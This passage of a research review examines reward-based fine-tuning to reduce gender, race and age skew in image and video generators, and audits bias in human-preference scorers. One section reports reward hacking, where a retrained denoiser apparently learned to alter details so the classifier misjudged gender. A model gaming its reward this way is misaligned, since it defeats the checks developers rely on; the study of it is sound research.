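$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c_i\ge C]\,\big(-\log h_{y_i}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $y_i$ is the label for image $x_i$, and $c_i$ is the confidence. $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A face labeled "woman" adds 1.20 to the sum if the classifier assigns that label a probability of 30 percent, and 0.11 if it assigns 90 percent.

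Suppose the target is an even split, but only 4 of the 24 faces are women. The ten most female-looking faces get the label "woman", the ten most male-looking get "man", and the four in between don't count because the confidence in their labels is too low. The loss therefore pushes six of the male faces to become female and leaves the rest of the batch mostly unchanged.

Two further terms limit damage to the images. The first keeps each image close to the one the original model makes from the same noise. Its weight is 25 times smaller for a face whose gender has to change than for an image that needs no change. The second favors faces that resemble photographs of real people.

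Like DRaFT, the method computes gradients backward from the finished image through the sampling steps. Shen and colleagues found that the exact gradient became huge and erratic for the earliest, noisiest steps. In a trial run, the loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 updates. They fixed this by treating the input to each step as given and weighting all the steps equally.

They trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. They measured gender bias as the difference between the shares of men and women, and racial bias as the average difference in share over all pairs of four racial groups.

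| Trained to balance | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias in gender-race combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible value | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A gender bias of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to a split of 58 to 42. The gender test used 60 images per occupation, and with that few images even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.1 by chance, so a score of 0.16 means little of the original skew is left. On the same test, Unified Concept Editing reduced the bias only to 0.59, and the projection method DebiasVL increased it to 0.98.

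Shen and colleagues added an age target of 75 percent young and 25 percent old, with the boundary at about 40 years. The trained model drew old people 24.8 percent of the time, and this share varied much less between occupations than in the original model, which drew every senator as old. A model could meet such a target by drawing young white women and old Black men, so they applied the age target separately within each combination of gender and race.

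### One score for 16 portraits

Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest used a simpler reward on a much larger set of prompts. They had a captioning model describe 240 million Pinterest images of people, removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity, and used the rest as prompts for Stable Diffusion 2. In each round of training, the model made 16 images for each of 128 prompts. A classifier sorted each prompt's 16 images into four skin tones. The reward was the negative of the statistical parity distance, so a set with four images of each tone scored highest.

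All 16 images share this score, including those that made the balance worse. GRPO compares images of the same prompt with one another, so a shared score would give it no training signal. Zhang and colleagues instead compare scores across the whole round, so training favors groups that happened to be more balanced than the others. The misplaced credit averages out only over many groups, and random variation in a 16-image sample adds more noise.

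On portraits of people in 100 occupations, the distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453. If one skin tone dominates and the other three share the rest equally, the dominant tone went from about 11.7 portraits in 16 to about 10.3, where perfect balance would be 4. The training therefore shifted one or two portraits in every 16 away from the dominant tone, a real but modest gain. On another set of prompts describing people with random objects, the distance fell from 0.576 to 0.498.

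Zhang and colleagues also trained models on two other rewards, ImageReward and a score for drawing all the objects in the prompt, and trained one model on all three rewards at once. The scores in this table are averages over several sets of prompts.

| Trained on | ImageReward (higher is better) | Object score (higher is better) | Skin-tone distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
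| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Objects | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on human preference alone made the skew worse, from about 11.9 portraits in 16 to about 13.1 by the same conversion. Training on skin tone alone made the pictures less appealing and less complete. The model trained on all three rewards improved on every measure. It achieved 84 percent of the specialized models' gain in preference, 66 percent in objects and 77 percent in skin tone. The paper reports that it kept over 80 percent of the specialized models' performance, but that figure compares final scores, so the original model's score inflates it.

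### Fair-GRPO

Fair-GRPO, by Chen and colleagues, gives each image its own reward. If the model makes $N$ images from a prompt and $n$ of them belong to the same group as a particular image, that image's reward is

$$r=\log\frac{N-n}{n}.$$

Suppose eight portraits of a dentist show six men and two women. Each portrait of a man gets a reward of log(2/6), or about −1.1, and each portrait of a woman gets log(6/2), or about +1.1. GRPO then makes portraits of women more likely and portraits of men less likely. The average reward is −0.55 for this group and 0 for a group of four men and four women, so an even split has the highest average reward.

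With more than two categories, the method subtracts the average of the categories' rewards, so that equal shares again score 0. It limits each reward to between −5 and 5 and adds up the rewards for gender, age and race. Chen and colleagues also give a version for unequal targets, which compares the number of images in a group with the number the developer wants.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts with 20 images per prompt. Its overall HoloFair score rose from 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect balance. On default prompts such as "a person", the score rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Gender was already balanced there, so the gain came from age and race. On loaded prompts such as "a professional person", the score rose from 0.37 to 0.56, although balance got worse in some cases. The next table gives the normalized entropy before and after training for four of the nine loaded words.

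| Word | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.52 | 0.68, 0.93 |
| Poor | 0.62, 0.84 | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.83, 0.91 |
| Professional | 0.84, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.31 | 0.55, 0.87 |
| Successful | 0.40, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.41 | 0.70, 0.77 |

Racial balance improved for all nine words, but age became less balanced for five of them and gender for three. The less common gender's share fell from about 27 percent to about 21 percent for "professional", and from about 8 percent to 5.5 percent for "successful". A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss that the model's depiction of success had become more stereotyped.

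### MultiMaxPO

Onoda and colleagues reward a set of images for containing a good example of every group. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores each image on each group, takes the best score for each group, and adds these up. For a set $S$ of $k$ images and $D$ groups, the score is

$$G(S)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{x\in S}\,r_d(x),$$

where $r_d(x)$ is how strongly image $x$ appears to belong to group $d$, from 0 to 1. A second clear example of the same group adds almost nothing, while the first example of a missing group adds a lot.

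If the classifier is always certain and group $d$ makes up a share $q_d$ of the model's images, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big].$$

For sets of two dentists, a model that draws 80 percent men averages a score of 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32. An even split averages 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and a model that draws only men averages 1. Equal shares give the highest average for any set size $k$ of at least 2. With $k=1$, every mix scores the same, which is why the single-image baseline failed.

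An image's credit is what the set would lose without it. In this invented example, a classifier rates three portraits on three groups:

| Portrait | Group A | Group B | Group C | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All three portraits look most like group A, so Fair-GRPO would count three members of A and reward them equally. MultiMaxPO gives the most credit to portrait 3, the best available example of both B and C. Training can therefore start to move the model towards a group before any image clearly belongs to that group. In practice, the method makes 16 images per prompt and averages the credit over many smaller sets drawn from them. It also subtracts a baseline, so images that repeat a well-covered group get negative credit.

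Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts about "a person", with CLIP as the classifier, and tested it on 200 occupations with 16 images each. FairFace, which wasn't part of the training, measured these shares in one run:

| Perceived race | Original model (%) | After MultiMaxPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56.6 | 27.2 |
| Latino | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| Asian | 10.4 | 19.1 |
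| Indian | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Black | 3.4 | 8.4 |

On a fairness score where 1 means equal shares, the model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on average over three runs. A reimplementation of Fair-GRPO's counting rule reached 0.56, though the researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully. FairImagen reached 0.52. Weak Guidance, which needs no training, reached 0.74, but its images matched the prompts much less closely. On FLUX.1-dev, MultiMaxPO raised the score from 0.39 to 0.58 after training on far fewer images.

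These scores pool all 200 occupations, so a model that drew only women for half of them and only men for the other half would get a perfect gender score. Within single occupations, the improvement is much smaller. All five racial groups appeared among the 16 images for 19 percent of occupations, up from 9 percent, whereas a balanced model would reach 86 percent. The average number of groups per occupation rose from 3.3 to 3.7. Shen and colleagues measured bias within each occupation, so their result is more convincing on this point, although they used an older model and fewer racial groups.

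### Does the model learn to fool the classifier?

Shen and colleagues found a clear case of this. Stable Diffusion showed nearly the same gender bias whether they trained its text encoder (0.23) or its denoiser (0.22). But with the retrained denoiser, the model sometimes drew faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and the lead author saw as the other. The denoiser had apparently learned to change fine details that the classifier relies on. The bias figures came from a separately trained classifier, which seems to have missed the problem too. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the text encoder, which can change the description that guides the image but has less control over individual pixels.

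Chen and colleagues report that Fair-GRPO avoided reward hacking, citing the HoloFair score, which rose along with the reward during training. This check can't detect whether the model learned to exploit the classifier's errors, since both numbers come from the same classifier, but it does show that the gain carries over to prompts outside the training set. Image quality scores barely changed, which rules out the crudest kinds of reward hacking.

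MultiMaxPO has stronger evidence because two evaluators that weren't used in training, FairFace and a vision-language model, also measured large gains. Their scores also showed mild over-optimization. When Onoda and colleagues increased the set size $k$ from 5 to 13, the fairness score from CLIP, the classifier used in training, rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but the other two evaluators' scores fell slightly. The main experiment used $k = 5$, the number of racial groups.

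No people judged the generated images, and agreement between classifiers doesn't prove which group a face belongs to. In one test, CLIP labeled 212 of 500 real photographs of white people as Latino. All three evaluators agreed on only 14 to 26 percent of the generated images that FairFace labeled Indian or Latino, so the increases for those two groups in the table are uncertain. The overall gain is better supported, since the fairness score rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on images where all three agreed.

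### New prompts

The gains usually shrink when the test prompts look different from the training prompts. Shen and colleagues trained on a fixed template, "a photo of the face of" a person in an occupation. With new occupations in the same template, the race bias fell from 0.42 to 0.09. On 40 ordinary web captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", it fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. Gender bias on those captions was 0.32 after training. (The paper gives 1.60 for the original model, which must be a misprint because the measure can't exceed 1.)

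With 150 captions of this kind added to the training prompts, the race bias on 19 new captions fell from 0.37 to 0.19. The corrected model also worked fairly well for pictures of two or three people, although its training prompts had asked for only one person.

MultiMaxPO's gain also shrank when the prompts were reworded. Measured with FairFace, it was about 0.28 on the standard test prompts but only about 0.11 on each of three other phrasings, such as "a portrait of" a person in an occupation.

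A correction can also worsen bias when the model's bias on the training prompts is the opposite of its bias on the test prompts. FLUX.1-dev drew 91 percent women for a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65 percent men for the test occupations. Training on the neutral prompts therefore taught it to draw more men. On the test occupations, MultiMaxPO left the share of men at 65 percent, and the counting rule raised it to 71 percent. When Onoda and colleagues trained on other occupations instead, MultiMaxPO reduced the share of men to about 60 percent. Both genders still appeared among the 16 images for only 56 percent of the test occupations, up from 52 percent before training, whereas a balanced model would show both for almost every occupation.

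Something similar may have happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which started with an almost even gender split over the 200 occupations. The split, as measured with CLIP, was about 63 to 37 after training with the counting rule and about 53 to 47 after training with MultiMaxPO. A developer should therefore measure the skew on the prompts that people will use before deciding what to correct.

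### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Balancing one attribute can make another more skewed. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, training for racial balance alone raised the gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Training for both gender and race lowered the share of old people from 20.2 to 14.7 percent, and it rose again only when training also targeted age. The share may have fallen because classifiers recognize the intended groups more easily in young faces, though the paper doesn't test this.

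Fair-GRPO rewards gender, age and race separately, so it can miss skews in their combinations, as the HoloFair score can. The methods from Shen and colleagues and from Onoda and colleagues can reward combinations directly, but the number of groups grows quickly. Five races and two genders make ten groups, and adding three age bands would make 30. MultiMaxPO would then need more than 30 images per prompt at its recommended setting, and many of the groups would rarely appear in them. The method also can't introduce a group that the model never draws.

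### Prompts that state a group

Training prompts in all four projects mostly leave demographics unspecified, so the models get little training on explicit demographic requests. Shen and colleagues tested one such request, for a painting of a woman. Their corrected model still drew only women, and it drew more Asian women than before but no more Black or Indian women, so the racial correction only partly carried over. The other three papers report no such test, and none of the four tests historical prompts like those that caused problems for Gemini. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

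The models don't seem to add people to images for unrelated prompts. On 80 prompts for subjects such as landscapes and food, MultiMaxPO put people in 1.6 percent of the pictures, compared with 2.2 percent for the original model.

### Image quality

Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO had almost no effect on automatic scores for image quality and prompt match, though some scores rose slightly. Shen and colleagues also checked images from 19 real user prompts for flaws by eye. Most images stayed close to the originals, but some faces had an unnatural texture, cartoons could look noisier, and the model seemed worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg. Training on several kinds of prompts at once also appeared to produce more faces that blended male and female features, a change that is easy to miss in average quality scores.

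## What do human-preference rewards do to safety and fairness?

Developers usually reward pictures that people are likely to enjoy, often as scored by PickScore, ImageReward or HPS, rather than rewarding safety or demographic balance. If people's choices favour revealing pictures or one demographic group, a scorer can learn the same bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested these three scorers and several others for such biases.

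### Who rated the pictures?

PickScore's data came from a web app described in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). Users typed their own prompts, saw two pictures and chose the one they preferred or marked a tie. The researchers blocked a list of explicit phrases and banned users who generated explicit content. They acknowledge that some explicit pictures remained and that users' biases may have entered the data. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier investigation that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

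For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labeling company. The annotators scored each picture's realism and match to the prompt, ticked boxes for problems such as sexual or violent content, and then ranked the pictures. They were instructed to rank a less toxic picture above one that matched the prompt better. The annotators found no pictures that demeaned a protected group, though they had a box for it, so ImageReward had no examples of that problem to learn from. These checks also wouldn't have revealed a skew across many pictures.

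Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had 57 contractors rank pictures for *Human Preference Score v2*. The written guidance put beauty and freedom from defects above the match to the prompt. It didn't mention harm or fairness, though the researchers had filtered out explicit prompts beforehand.

| Scorer | Who judged | What they judged | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | Personal preference | 584,000 |
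| ImageReward | Hired annotators | Match to prompt, realism and harmlessness | 137,000 |
| HPSv2 | 57 contractors | Beauty and quality, then match to prompt | 798,000 |

A mild tendency among raters can have a large effect after training. All three scorers learn from essentially the loss given earlier for ImageReward. Suppose raters choose the lighter-skinned person in 60 percent of otherwise equal pairs. The loss is then lowest when the lighter-skinned person scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose a developer uses this score to train an image model that initially draws both groups equally often, with a drift penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$. By the formula given earlier for the ideal model, the ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people becomes $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 60 to 1, so lighter-skinned people make up about 98 percent of the people drawn.

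### Optimizing pictures for a score

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, a technique that improves pictures from fast, one-step models without changing their weights. It adjusts the starting noise $\varepsilon$ over 100 rounds:

$$\varepsilon\leftarrow\varepsilon+\eta\,\nabla_\varepsilon\big[K(\varepsilon)+\lambda R(G(\varepsilon,c),c)\big].$$

Here $G$ is the image model, $c$ is the prompt and $R$ is the score. The step size is $\eta$, $K$ keeps the noise realistic, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. A negative $\lambda$ lowers the score instead of raising it.

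The first experiment used prompts for full-body photos of women and men, many doing everyday things such as eating pizza or riding a bike. A classifier rated the explicit content of each picture before and after optimization as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted everything above neutral as flagged. Optimizing for PickScore raised the flagged rate by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. (The paper writes "19%" and "7%", but its formula subtracts the rate before optimization from the rate after.) The examples include people losing clothes and taking sexualized poses that the prompts didn't ask for.

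Because image classifiers can flag women too readily, the researchers also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so classifier bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. PickScore had the largest effect of the scorers tested. ImageReward showed a similar gap on one of the three image models, even though its annotators had instructions to mark down sexual content.

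### Does optimization change who is in the picture?

The prompts in the second experiment covered 15 occupations and didn't mention gender or race. The researchers first searched for starting noise that would make the model draw, for example, an Asian woman for "photo of a doctor". They then optimized that noise for each score and checked whether the person still appeared to belong to the same group.

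With both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people were classified as White afterwards. Across all non-White groups, the share that changed to White was 89.2 percent for HPS, 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for plain CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39 percent of the pictures of women into pictures of men, and CLIP changed more than 26 percent.

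The search might have found unusual noise, in which case any disturbance would have returned the picture to the model's default, which is often a White person. To test this, the researchers also ran the optimization in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White people then mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other pictures changed to Black. This suggests that the scores themselves contributed to the direction of the change.

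The race labels are less certain. The researchers assigned them by comparing each picture's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of photographs of people who had self-reported their race and gender. HPS is a version of CLIP, so the scorer and the classifier may share errors. ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and gave similar results, so shared errors probably aren't the main explanation.

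### Testing the scorers directly

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing pictures without optimizing anything. They used three collections of counterfactual image sets, in which the pictures in each set show nearly the same face or scene but differ in the person's apparent race or gender. The match isn't perfect, since earrings, facial hair or backgrounds can also change. For each prompt, they fitted

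$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\text{error},$$

where $s$ is the score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scorer ignored race and gender, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ would be close to zero. A $\beta_2$ of 0.5 would mean that pictures of women scored half a standard deviation higher than matching pictures of men.

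HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest on average. This held even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so these two scorers seem to favor pictures of White people regardless of the prompt. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, ranked pictures of White people above those of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones, which is closer to a stereotype.

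On average, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps were for occupations. These gaps followed US employment figures, with men tending to score higher for mostly male occupations and women for mostly female ones. However, men also outscored women in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women did not outscore men in mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, probably because these gave the scorer more evidence of the occupation.

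If a service generates several pictures and shows the user only the one with the highest score, these gaps affect who appears, even if the service doesn't optimize anything.

### What the noise experiments leave open

The audit's main limitation is that it didn't retrain any weights. It used ReNO, which optimizes the starting noise of fast models to raise the score of each picture separately. Fine-tuning spreads its changes over many prompts, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the effect could be much weaker. When Pinterest's researchers trained a model's weights on ImageReward, skin-tone variety fell only slightly. The audit shows the direction in which these scores shift images, but its percentages can't be taken as estimates for fine-tuned models.

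### From preference data to tuned video models

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) retrained the weights of video models rather than image models. They traced the skew from the preference data to the scorers and then to the finished videos.

Some image pairs in the HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic preference datasets show a man in one picture and a woman doing the same thing in the other. In these pairs, HPSv2 raters more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. Pick-a-Pic users more often chose the woman for 11 of 18, a split that could easily be chance.

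Next, they generated pictures of men and women in 42 activities and scored them against prompts that didn't mention gender. Finally, they tuned a fast version of the video model VideoCrafter2 on each scorer and counted the men and women in its videos. The score gap in this table is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The shares of men are calculated from the paper's bias scores.

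| Scorer used for tuning | Score gap | Men in the videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69 |

The videos shifted towards men or women, whichever scored higher, and two versions of the same scorer had opposite effects. Preference training can therefore reduce a skew by accident if the scorer's bias is opposite to the model's.

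However, the size of a reward model's gender preference doesn't reliably predict how much tuning will shift the output. HPSv2.1 favored women only slightly, yet the share of men fell by 29 points. The output may also shift in the opposite direction. Other developers had tuned VideoCrafter2 on HPSv2.1 and two video scorers to make T2V-Turbo, which generated slightly more men than VideoCrafter2 did. The other two scorers may have outweighed HPSv2.1.

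For race, the paper's main measure is misleading. After tuning on HPSv2.0, the measured overrepresentation of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37, but their implied share fell only from 89 to 87 percent. The figures are consistent with subtracting an equal share based only on the groups that appeared, and the number of those groups fell from four to two. The implied share of White people was 93 percent with HPSv2.1 and 88 percent with PickScore.

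The two studies also differ on which groups the scorers favor. In the direct tests by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest average score of seven groups and Middle Eastern people the highest, though the differences were small. In the audit, White people scored highest. The studies used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a scorer favors the same racial groups in every kind of picture.

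### Do safety rewards inherit the problem?

Safety training could change the demographic mix of generated images if it uses human-preference scorers. SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues) shifts unsafe prompts towards safe phrases, then scores with HPSv2, a human-preference model. The paper highlights results for nudity, other inappropriate content, GenEval accuracy and HPSv2 score. None of these measures covers the demographics of the people pictured, so they can't show whether safety training changed the mix.

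The reward formula shows two ways in which it might. Suppose two equally safe pictures of the same scene show different people, and let $d$ be the difference between their embeddings. For an unsafe prompt with embedding $z$, their rewards differ by

$$\frac{d\cdot z+\alpha\,(d\cdot v)}{\lVert z+\alpha v\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the safe direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. The first term is the preference that HPSv2 already has for that prompt. The second comes from the safe phrases, and it could favor men if HPSv2 places pictures of women closer to the explicit phrases. That is plausible, given the gender bias in safety checkers. Training could then make the model look safer partly by drawing fewer women.

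Even a small difference could matter, because GRPO can exaggerate it. But most of the harmless training prompts are about objects, which limits how much the model learns about people from them. Counting the people in pictures generated from neutral prompts before and after training would be an easy way to settle the question.

AlignGuard doesn't use a scorer, so it can't inherit bias from one. But its safe and unsafe images could still differ in which groups of people they show, and training would then favor the groups in the safe images.

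### Can the scorers be repaired?

Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data, training and optimization methods but don't test any. Cai and colleagues tested a fix for gender bias. They assembled 2.94 million pairs of pictures that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender, and labeled the picture of the woman as the better one in every pair. They then added about 538,000 ordinary pairs from the HPSv2 data and trained a new scorer on all of them.

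Tuning the video model on this scorer lowered the share of men from 90 to 65 percent. Tuning it on a second scorer, trained with the labels reversed, raised the share to 98 percent. The two scorers differed only in which gender the labels favored, so this is good evidence that preference data can cause a skew as well as correct one.

This reward is a crude correction for gender skew. Like any reward that scores single images and favors one group, it doesn't aim for an even split, and it would worsen the skew for any activity in which the model already draws mostly women. It also didn't address race. It left a slightly larger male majority than HPSv2.1, which wasn't designed to correct the skew.

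Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral scorer, arguing that it would reinforce the model's existing skew. They didn't test this. With a drift penalty, a neutral scorer should leave the skew unchanged, and developers would need another method to remove it. Pinterest's joint training, which added a separate reward for skin-tone balance, is more promising for image models because it improved both preference scores and balance.

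Another option is to fit a separate reward for each user. *Pick-a-Pic* records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit rewards for 631 of the dataset's users. This avoids imposing an average taste on everybody, but a personal reward could reproduce that person's prejudices.

Switching to a newer scorer, such as *HPSv3* (2025), doesn't by itself fix bias, since HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 had opposite gender preferences. Developers can test any new scorer on counterfactual image sets before training with it. Those sets should include the kinds of pictures their users request, because the racial rankings differed so much between the two studies.
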